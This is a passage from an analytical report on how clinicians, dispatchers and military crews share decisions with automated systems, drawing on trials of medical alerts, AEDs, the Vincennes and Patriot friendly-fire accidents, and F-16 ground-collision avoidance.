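The alerts also could not have improved recognition by much. The trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5 percent of them, so following every alert would have added only 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, which meant they could be confident of finding an effect only if dispatchers accepted nearly every correct alert. If the alerts had led dispatchers to recognise half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, a trial of this size would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting the improvement. The result is therefore good evidence that dispatchers did not simply follow the alerts, but only weak evidence that alerts do nothing.

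Even a dispatcher who accepted every alert at once would have gained only about 20 seconds. In many calls, dispatchers had probably almost reached their own conclusion when the alert appeared, much as doctors in the paediatric trauma vignettes had usually answered before they saw a recommendation. Blomberg and colleagues also think they should have trained dispatchers more, and that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and used what they learned in calls without alerts. This would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

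The service could have made use of the software's advantage by sending a full cardiac arrest response after every alert by default. It would then have recognised 54 more arrests during the trial and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each additional arrest. Total ambulance dispatches would have risen by only 2.7 percent, which a city with spare ambulances could probably accept, but a city with none to spare would have to divert some from other patients. An intermediate rule could have the dispatcher ask two fixed questions after every alert, whether the patient is awake and whether he is breathing normally, and send the full response unless both answers are clearly yes.

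These calls date from 2018 and 2019, and software for analysing speech has improved greatly since then. Fewer false alarms would give dispatchers more reason to trust an alert, but wouldn't help with arrests they were about to recognise anyway.

### Ranking patients who have to wait

When dispatchers have more patients than ambulances, they must decide who gets the first one available. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied this decision at two sites in Sweden in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. When ambulances ran short, the researchers randomly assigned adults whom a nurse had already classed as low priority to one of two groups. Dispatchers saw a machine-learning estimate of each patient's risk for one group and followed current practice for the other. The main outcome concerned where the first available ambulance went, so it measured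 the quality of the decision, not survival.

This arrangement avoids part of the problem in Copenhagen. The nurse has already decided that each patient needs an ambulance, and the software only helps to rank them. A wrong estimate may make someone wait longer, but it doesn't send an ambulance to someone who doesn't need one. The estimate also reaches the dispatcher before she has chosen between patients.

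*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a much larger effect in hospital triage. The trial randomly assigned 18,000 patients in Istanbul to AI-supported triage or one of two standard systems. With AI support, the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61 percent lower than with the Manchester Triage System, a widely used set of rules for sorting patients by urgency. Complications fell from 10.25 to 4.42 percent.

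The result needs replication before a hospital relies on it. The study has only one author, Boğa, although it covers waiting times, errors, complications, legal issues and satisfaction for 18,000 people. Triage also affects only how soon and where patients are treated, so better sorting alone could explain the result only if a large share of deaths under the older system resulted from patients waiting in the wrong place. Auditing a sample of those deaths for wrong triage categories would directly test this explanation.

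Little other research is comparable to the Copenhagen trial. The review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* found six studies from 2020 to 2025, all observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations or system development trials. A more recent review by Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, set out to evaluate how well such systems diagnose and predict, but the Copenhagen trial shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee that staff will decide differently.

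### Alerts that start a team's response

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter in a procedure called thrombectomy, but first somebody has to notice the blockage on a scan and bring together neurologists, anaesthetists, nurses and transport staff. An alert that reaches everyone at once can let them prepare at the same time.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of stroke-detection software at four hospitals in the Houston area. The software analyzed each scan and sent its result to the stroke team's phones, usually within five minutes. The team could view the images and exchange messages in the same application. Doctors still decided whether to operate.

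The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals start without the alerts and switch them on one after another. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it needed more time to prepare. Researchers can then compare hospitals that have switched with those that haven't yet, and so partly separate the effect of the alerts from general improvement over time.

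| Measure | Before the alerts (140 patients) | With the alerts (103 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to start of thrombectomy, median | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| First scan to start of thrombectomy, median | 85 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Arrival to clot-dissolving drug, median | 30 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Died | 31% | 13% |
| Independent after 90 days | 32% | 42% |

After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the alerts shortened the time from arrival to thrombectomy by 11.2 minutes (95 percent interval 4.2 to 18.2). Most of the time saved was between the scan and the procedure, where the alert should help. The time to treatment with the clot-dissolving drug did not change significantly.

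The effect on patients is much less certain. Deaths fell from 31 to 13 percent, far more than an 11-minute gain could plausibly produce. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say they can't clearly explain the drop. They note that patients treated after the switch had fewer blockages in the internal carotid artery and less bleeding in the brain, although neither difference was significant. The chance of living independently after 90 days did not differ significantly, and the trial was too small to detect the modest benefit expected from 11 minutes.

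It is also unclear which part of the package saved the time. The application combined a detector, mobile images and a shared message channel, and staff knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded. A hospital might get some of the benefit by having a radiologist send a group message. The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it can't show how often false alerts disturbed teams.

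Newer studies report similar or larger gains but have weaker designs. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, compared 84 patients treated before one hospital introduced the same product in July 2020 with 138 treated afterwards. Treatment was faster in the later group, but the hospital may have improved in other ways over those four years, and one author works for the manufacturer. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes another before-and-after comparison, with 262 patients, in which treatment began 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. The transfer result suggests that alerts could save the most time when two hospitals have to coordinate. The Houston trial didn't test this because it excluded transferred patients.

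#### Sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to detect because no single scan or test identifies it. SCREEN, the largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts, included 60,055 patients on the wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. An alert appeared if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. Under the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a doctor each had to acknowledge it. The alert recommended an assessment and possible treatments but did not start any of them.

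Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports that nurses acknowledged alerts for 73 percent of the patients who triggered one, and doctors for 72 percent. Within the next 12 hours, however, staff measured blood lactate, which helps to identify severe sepsis, in only 14 percent of these patients, compared with 10 percent when the alert was hidden. They gave intravenous fluids to 14 percent, compared with 7 percent when the alert was hidden. Some patients may have already had the lactate test or not needed it, but a hospital that counts acknowledgements as adherence could greatly overestimate how much its staff have changed their practice.

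Deaths in hospital within 90 days were almost identical, at 3.2 percent with visible alerts and 3.1 percent without. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with visible alerts (95 percent interval 7 to 23 percent). Both results can be correct because the wards switched to visible alerts one group at a time, as in the stroke trial, while the pandemic changed who was in hospital. Nearly 12 percent of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with about 5 percent in the other group.

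Suppose that, without alerts, 3 percent of patients who enter a trial early would die, as would 4 percent of those who enter late, and that alerts reduce the risk by 15 percent. If all the patients with alerts enter late, while 60 percent of those without alerts enter early and 40 percent late, then 3.4 percent of each group die. The raw death rates are the same even though the alerts save lives. A result adjusted for the change in risk over time is only as reliable as the estimate of that change, which is difficult to make during a pandemic.

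With alerts, the adjusted odds were 24 percent higher for an emergency call for a patient in cardiac or respiratory arrest, 20 percent higher for starting dialysis or a similar treatment, and 30 percent higher for a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on. Fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure. More tests and antibiotics could plausibly help patients with sepsis and harm some of those without it, so a protocol that makes staff act sooner also needs a rule for stopping treatment when the tests are negative.

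Two smaller randomised trials measured how soon patients received antibiotics. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which a warning in the patient's record also notified a pharmacist automatically. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The protocol may have saved those 40 minutes because it gives a second person the specific task of preparing the drug. The trial took place in one hospital, so the staff's enthusiasm may also have contributed.

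In a Thai emergency department, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 percent, and the share who received them within three hours from 89.0 to 94.5 percent. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the median time fell from 50 to 46 minutes, which was not a significant difference. Staff were already quick, so the alert could speed up little except the slower cases.

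The most frequently cited evidence that machine-learning alerts save lives comes from a non-randomised study of a system called TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on quickly. They may have responded sooner to patients with clearer symptoms, or on wards with more staff, and either could affect survival. The same review reports that a widely installed rival, the Epic Sepsis Model, detected only 33 percent of cases in an independent test, and that only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Rehearsing the response to such inaccurate alerts can't help a team much.

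### A machine that decides whether to shock

Unlike these alerts, an automated external defibrillator (AED) makes the medical decision itself. It divides the work with its user as follows.

| Step | Who does it | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the collapse, call for help and fetch the device | User | The patient goes untreated |
| Switch it on and stick two pads to the chest | User, following spoken instructions | The device can't read the heart rhythm |
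| Analyse the rhythm while nobody touches the patient | Device | The analysis goes ahead |
| Decide whether a shock could help, and charge if so | Device | The decision stands |
| Deliver the shock | User, by pressing a button | There is no shock |
| Resume CPR until the next analysis | User, following spoken instructions | Blood stops flowing |

Some models also carry out the fifth step. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* distinguishes an "automated" device, which advises a shock and waits for the operator to act, from an "automatic" one, which delivers the shock even if the operator does nothing.

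The ship's officer in the earlier example could veto the machine's launch. With an AED, the device can also block the user, because pressing the button does nothing if it finds no shockable rhythm. This suits a bystander who can't read a heart rhythm and might otherwise shock somebody who has only fainted. The decision requires only one kind of information, which the pads provide directly. The device also meets most of the conditions that ambulance clinicians described to Hou and colleagues, because it gives spoken instructions, needs no typing or internet connection, and lets the user keep watching the patient.

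The Public Access Defibrillation trial, published in 2004, provides randomised evidence that giving AEDs to the public saves lives. Researchers trained volunteers in CPR at places such as shopping centres and apartment buildings, and equipped some of them with AEDs. Thirty patients survived to leave hospital in the places with AEDs, compared with 15 in the places without (p = 0.03), and no one received an inappropriate shock. The numbers are small, but the trial compared the whole protocol of training, equipment and roles with CPR training alone.

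Records of everyday use are harder to interpret. Nas, Thannhauser and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in automated external defibrillator use and survival after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, compared Dutch patients from 2013 to 2016 with patients from 2008 to 2011. More volunteers gave CPR and more used AEDs in the later period, so comparing the two periods can't separate the effect of the device from that of the additional CPR.

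#### When a trained person could do it

Hospitals bought AEDs in the hope of repeating this success. *Automated External Defibrillators and Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Chan, Krumholz and colleagues, 2010) examined 11,695 cardiac arrests at 204 American hospitals that had introduced AEDs on general wards. Staff used an AED in 39 percent of cases. Of those patients, 16.3 percent survived to leave hospital, compared with 19.3 percent of patients treated without one. After adjustment, survival with an AED was 15 percent lower.

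The patient's heart rhythm largely explains the difference from public use. Only about one in five of these patients had a rhythm that a shock could correct, and their survival was about the same with an AED (38.4 percent) as without one (39.8 percent). Among patients whose rhythm a shock couldn't correct, 10.4 percent survived with an AED and 15.4 percent without. The device couldn't help these patients, but CPR had to pause while it analysed their rhythm. Trained staff with a manual defibrillator can read the rhythm themselves and keep the pause short.

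The study was observational, so staff may have used AEDs on patients who were already less likely to survive, for example because nobody had found them quickly. Chan and colleagues matched patients by hospital unit and found the same pattern on wards with and without heart monitors, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study is stronger evidence that AEDs failed to improve survival in hospitals than that they caused deaths.

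An AED's value therefore depends on who would act without it. The Australian cardiologist Peter Thompson, responding to the study in MJA InSight+'s *Hospital heart attack findings a shock* (2010), said that critical care areas with well-trained staff don't need AEDs, but he made an exception for wards far from the resuscitation team. Wurmb, Vollmer and colleagues write in *Monitoring of in-hospital cardiac arrest events* (2015) that the first people to reach the patient on such a ward are usually nurses who haven't learned to analyse heart rhythms. A hospital's protocol could have the first nurse attach an AED and the resuscitation team switch to manual control on arrival.

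*Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* cites registry data in which more than 30 percent of patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital waited over two minutes for defibrillation. Survival was 38 percent when the shock came within three minutes and 21 percent when it came later. The paper reports a randomised trial of a device that monitors a patient's rhythm and can shock automatically. Attaching it in advance removes the time it takes to find the patient and fetch equipment, which an ordinary AED can't shorten. But the automatic shock also removes the user's chance to stop a mistaken one, so the case for the device depends on how rarely it misreads a conscious patient's rhythm.

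### Usual care as the comparison

Most of these trials compare a new protocol with usual care, in which roles are already fixed. The Copenhagen dispatchers had six weeks of training and followed set instructions, and the four Houston hospitals shared the same stroke procedures before the software arrived. The trials therefore estimate what a machine adds to an existing protocol. They don't compare roles settled in advance with roles negotiated during the emergency.

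A trial could make that comparison in a trauma bay. Some teams would follow a fixed rule for who responds to each prompt, and others would let the team leader assign prompts as they appeared. Researchers would need to record how often the discussion delayed treatment and how often it prevented a wrong decision. They would also have to train both groups equally, or they might credit the rule with the benefits of practice.

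There is less evidence about what happens when the machine is wrong. Researchers can't ethically plant false alerts that might harm patients, but they could learn more from errors that occur naturally. In Copenhagen, the software produced 4,283 false alerts after randomisation, and dispatchers could see about half of them. Blomberg and colleagues left these calls out of their main comparison because no cardiac arrest had occurred. Comparing how often dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response to calls with visible and hidden false alerts would measure how many unnecessary dispatches the alerts caused.

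## Accidents and service records of automated military systems

Accidents can reveal how crews respond to wrong information when lives are at stake. Military accidents are useful for studying protocols because armed forces set the machine's role before the fighting starts, and investigators can compare that role with recordings and testimony. They are also a biased sample, because crews' correct identifications don't prompt inquiries. Investigators can therefore learn from accidents how a protocol failed, but not how often it fails. The study *Meaning-less Human Control* has the same limit. The cases in its chapter on the operators of air-defence systems all involve a missile hitting the wrong aircraft. They cover the friendly aircraft shot down by the American Patriot system and three airliners.

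### What a crew settles before a target appears

The operating mode of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, determines what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

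Rules of engagement and identification criteria set beforehand determine which contacts a crew may fire at. When a contact meets them, an operator in semi-automatic mode still has to decide whether to fire, considering what the radar can't measure, such as whether friendly aircraft are due to return. In automatic mode, the operator has to notice that something is wrong and intervene in time. Drawing on more than 35 years of work with air-defence systems as an Army psychologist, Hawley (2017) describes the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence how it chooses and engages targets.

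Crews can also combine an automatic mode with a separate hold. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, one of the guns meant as the ship's last defense was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. This setup lets the crew check each target a second time, but releasing the hold can start the whole firing sequence.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system from the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where contacts are more numerous and easier to confuse. When it entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began to use it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. According to Hawley, there were anecdotal reports of near misses with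 friendly aircraft, but the Army came away with too much trust in the mode. Its use had become normal practice in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

### USS Vincennes against the clock

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

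The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its radar data and many of the crew's button presses. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these recordings with what the crew remembered.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | A new contact, sending an identification code of a type that any aircraft can use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
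| 06:50 | 63 km | The same code; 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 54 km | 7,000 feet | The ship announces that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 37 km | About 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 30 km | 11,230 feet | During this minute, an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
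| 06:54 | 19 km | 12,950 feet, still climbing | The captain fires two missiles; four operators later recall an altitude between 6,000 and 8,000 feet |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. The ship's identification equipment sent out a radio signal, and aircraft replied with a code. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but the separate unit that displayed the codes didn't follow the selected aircraft. It kept collecting replies from around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the supervisor may have correctly read a code from a military aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner.

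The altitude error is harder to explain, because the operator who reported the descent had a screen that should have shown the altitude rising. He may have read out the distance, which was falling, or confused the two numbers. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed another explanation, "scenario fulfilment", in which he was so convinced that a fighter was attacking that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Several operators also misremembered when the airliner was at 7,800 feet. It passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

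#### A check that would have taken seconds

The first false report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed it on without checking his console, which would have shown the true altitude. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he had found reliable. The captain was mainly watching the gunboats on the large displays, which couldn't show altitude, so he depended on what people told him.

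People believed each other over the combat system, whose data was correct, so automation bias doesn't explain this accident. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone. The ship also didn't fire by default. The captain had to turn a key, so he was fully "in the loop", but he had the wrong information.

The captain also waited longer to fire than the crew's plan required. His adviser asked to fire at 37 kilometres, but the captain waited until 19 because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. At the airliner's speed, this gave him about another minute and a half. Nobody used that time to check the identification or the altitude, and the only important new information was false.

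A change in the crew's roles had made such a check less likely. Before reaching the Gulf, the captain had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and given him responsibility for the air picture. This left an inexperienced officer in the post that normally coordinated the ship's air defence, and he acted largely as a console operator. The experienced officer also had to report on both the air and surface battles by radio. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the new arrangement deprived the captain of a second check. The coordinators' communication circuit had also become overloaded because many other operators were using it.

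#### What "unknown" meant

The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, given how much else remained uncertain. He also argued that without the F-14 report, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

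If Crist was right, requiring someone to confirm any report that could change the decision might have saved the airliner. Crowe himself recommended such a rule. But if Crowe was right about the captain's decision, better checking of the altitude would probably not have been enough. The underlying problem would then be that an unknown aircraft flying towards the ship counted as an enemy by default. In the missile example at the start of this report, by contrast, the label "unknown" prevents the machine from engaging on its own.

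An airliner's crew had few ways to show that their aircraft was not hostile. They could answer the ship's warnings, but those warnings identified the aircraft only by details such as course, speed and altitude, and the inquiry found them ambiguous. The pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and probably wasn't listening to the emergency frequency. Silence is strong evidence of hostility only if airliners usually answer, and American ships in the region had little chance to learn whether they did. Only two of the 150 challenges the ships issued in the month before the accident were to airliners.

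The frigate USS Sides, about 33 kilometres from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew judged the aircraft to be a commercial flight, and its captain concluded that it was no threat, partly because of its expected path past his ship and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He therefore reached the right decision without having to know what the aircraft was. But the aircraft wasn't flying directly towards him and he wasn't fighting gunboats, so his decision doesn't show that another captain on the Vincennes would have held fire.

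The Vincennes crew mostly followed its protocol, sending repeated warnings and obtaining its commander's agreement, although operators didn't always use the prescribed procedures on the internal communication circuits. The larger failures were that there was no rule for confirming decisive reports and that the identification rule suited open ocean better than a busy air route. The inquiry found that the captain had acted within the rules of engagement, but outsiders can't check that finding because the public version of its report omits most of those rules and the combat system's settings.

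The tapes also changed the public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first statement with the inquiry's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving and outside its air corridor. These claims closely matched what the crew believed, but all three were wrong. Without the recordings, investigators might have concluded that the crew had correctly identified an attack profile.

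The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, but would not discipline anyone. The inquiry recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a mode in which the identification unit follows the selected aircraft. The inquiry also led to the Navy's research programme on decisions under stress.

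### The Patriot losses of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its review but classified the full report. The summary has no second-by-second timeline like the one for the Vincennes, and the board warned in it that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

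The panel called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

Even a very reliable classifier will make some mistakes under those conditions. If each of about 60 Patriot batteries had observed every sortie, there would have been nearly 2.5 million observations, and two mistaken engagements would amount to fewer than one per million. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements in total, so 18 percent of them were against friendly aircraft. The 18 percent figure is more relevant to an operator who sees that the system is about to fire.

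#### The Tornado

Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The system classified the Tornado, a friendly aircraft, as one of these missiles, so the rule for a fast attack on the battery applied to it.

The coded identification system that should have marked friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries often had little contact with other air-defence units, so their operators had few independent sources to consult. The Defense Science Board also found that the batteries' operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley writes that in both losses the crews did what they had been trained to do.

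People made this error mainly by following a protocol. The protocol suited heavy missile attacks, in which almost every fast contact is hostile and hesitation is dangerous, but in Iraq almost every contact was friendly. To catch the mistake, an operator had to distrust the software in the situation where her training most strongly encouraged her to trust it.

#### The F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, according to Hawley, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before each launch. The system could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

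Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile destroyed an F-18. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

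In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been a harmless preparatory step. The new safeguard had given "ready" two meanings, and it didn't require anyone to check the mode before giving the order. Commanders had introduced the change during the war, so crews presumably had little chance to rehearse it. The protocol was therefore defective, even though everyone apparently obeyed the order.

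The change also left the director no time to veto a launch between making the launchers ready and firing. He could only abort the missile in flight. If the target were 20 kilometres away and the interceptor averaged 1,000 metres per second, he would have 20 seconds to realise that a battery had fired, recognise that the track was false and get an abort order to the crew. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement, arguing that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias.

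The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. This would help with aircraft, but real ballistic missiles still leave too little time for a person to manage each step. If a battery fires automatically at missiles but requires approval for aircraft, its protection against mistakes depends on the software classifying them correctly. Both 2003 losses began with a classification error. A safer rule could require a second source, such as another radar, to confirm a missile track before automatic fire begins, if the connection is fast enough.

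Friendly aircraft also endangered Patriot batteries. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which then bombed a radar. According to the Defense Science Board, the American aircrew believed the battery was an enemy missile system. To the aircrew, being tracked by radar could look like the start of an enemy attack.

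### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

In 2004, after the Patriot losses, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vigilance is hard to sustain when almost nothing happens. If one battery had engaged each of the nine Iraqi missiles, a crew would have faced a real missile about once every 200 days on duty. The crew of the Vincennes had the opposite problem, too many events at once, but in both cases people failed to question information they could have questioned.

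Even an alert operator may lack the skill to recognise the software's mistakes, because watching it classify contacts gives her little practice at classifying them herself. Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to oversee it. The Army had treated supervision as a lighter version of manual control, although a supervisor needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong and what evidence would reveal the error.

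In civil aviation, an American safety committee for private and other general aviation has linked overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills to fatal crashes in which pilots accidentally fly a working aircraft into the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). The committee says these factors can contribute, which doesn't establish how many of the crashes they cause.

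Realistic exercises could address both problems if they include contacts that only look like attackers. The inquiry into the Vincennes accident suggested flying some target drones on airliner routes, with airliner codes, close to simulated attackers. Crews would have to practise holding fire as well as firing. But false tracks are rarer in service than in such exercises, so an operator who does well in a two-hour exercise may still miss one after months of uneventful duty.

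### The last moment to pull up

Another solution is to leave the person in control and have the machine act only in the final seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began to fit to its F-16 fighters in 2014, does this when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target, and a warning may not make them react in time.

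The system runs in the background and repeatedly compares the aircraft's predicted path with the ground. Lockheed Martin, quoted in MobyGeek's *Pilots Passed Out Mid-Flight, AI Software Got The Aircraft Back Up Automatically*, lists precise navigation and the aircraft's performance among the inputs. From these, software can calculate how much height the aircraft needs to recover. Recovery must begin by the time the remaining height falls to that amount plus a margin.

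Suppose an F-16 dives at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second, and needs one second to roll upright before it can pull out. It loses about 177 metres during the roll. If it then pulls up at a steady 40 metres per second squared, its path curves with a radius of *v*²/*a* = 250²/40, or about 1,560 metres. The height lost in the curve is that radius multiplied by (1 − cos 45°), or about 458 metres. Without a safety margin, the recovery must begin about 635 metres above the ground, 3.6 seconds before the aircraft would otherwise hit it.

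A warning would have to come earlier, at about 990 metres if the pilot needs two seconds to react. A pilot attacking a ground target may intend to pull up between 990 and 635 metres, so the warning would often be unnecessary. Automatic recovery can wait until the pilot has almost no room left, which makes false activations rarer. Air Force Magazine reports that the system first saved a life when it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second".

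Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* explains that the pilot can resume manual control after the warning and automatic recovery. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can also override the system, so a conscious pilot who sees a reason to continue can refuse the recovery.

#### Why the rule is easier to write

The trigger depends on height, speed and terrain, which instruments and maps can supply. The software doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions or allow for deception. An air-defence crew may know an aircraft's exact position but not who is inside it or what they plan to do, and accurate radar data alone didn't settle those questions on the Vincennes.

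The machine also takes control only briefly. The pilot flies the rest of the mission, so he keeps practising and doesn't have to spend hours supervising software. When control returns to him, the aircraft is already climbing away from danger, which matters if he is still recovering consciousness.

An unnecessary pull-up does little harm, which also justifies acting on a small risk. If a crash is 1,000 times worse than a spoiled attack, the earlier formula for choosing a default gives a threshold of about a 0.1 percent chance of a crash. The threshold was 90 percent in the ship example, where a wrong launch could down an airliner. Even so, designers had reason to prevent needless activations, because pilots might switch off a system that interfered with their flying. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's combat aircraft, states that the system should activate only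 when a ground collision would otherwise occur.

#### Counting the pilots it saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, gives the official figure of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. An earlier statement from the laboratory, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch cited at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that ground-collision avoidance has saved three further aircraft, all F-22s.

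These counts come from organisations that developed, sell or use the system, and each save involves a judgement about what would have happened without it. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee from an allied country who passed out in an F-16 and survived because the system took over. The judgement is harder when the pilot was conscious and might have pulled up anyway, although the system activates so late that this is less likely.

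The laboratory estimates that flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these, which implies that it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 fatalities. The best test would compare crashes per flying hour in aircraft with and without the system, over the same years and on similar missions. A count of saves can't replace this comparison, because it leaves out unnecessary recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Most flights in which the system correctly does nothing also go unreported, although it is designed to avoid unnecessary interventions.

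The system can't prevent every crash, hence the remaining 2 percent. It can't recover an aircraft that no longer has enough height or speed, and an error in its position or terrain data could make it act too late. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported that Air Force testers were still working on fixes for problems that had emerged in service.

The armed forces have nevertheless extended Auto GCAS to other aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The Air Force has also developed a version that prevents collisions between aircraft. Rules for this version are harder to set in advance, because the other aircraft moves and its pilot may turn at the last moment. Designers have to decide which way each aircraft will go and what the system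 should do if the other aircraft doesn't carry it.

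## AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

In most of the AI-assisted targeting that journalists have described in recent wars, software nominates or ranks targets and a person must approve each attack. An air-defence battery in automatic mode, by contrast, fires unless an operator stops it. The planners of AI-assisted attacks also usually choose when to attack, so they have more time than a ship's crew facing an incoming missile. These conditions favour human control, but approval prevents mistakes only if the reviewer has the time and information to find them.

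### From sensor data to strike

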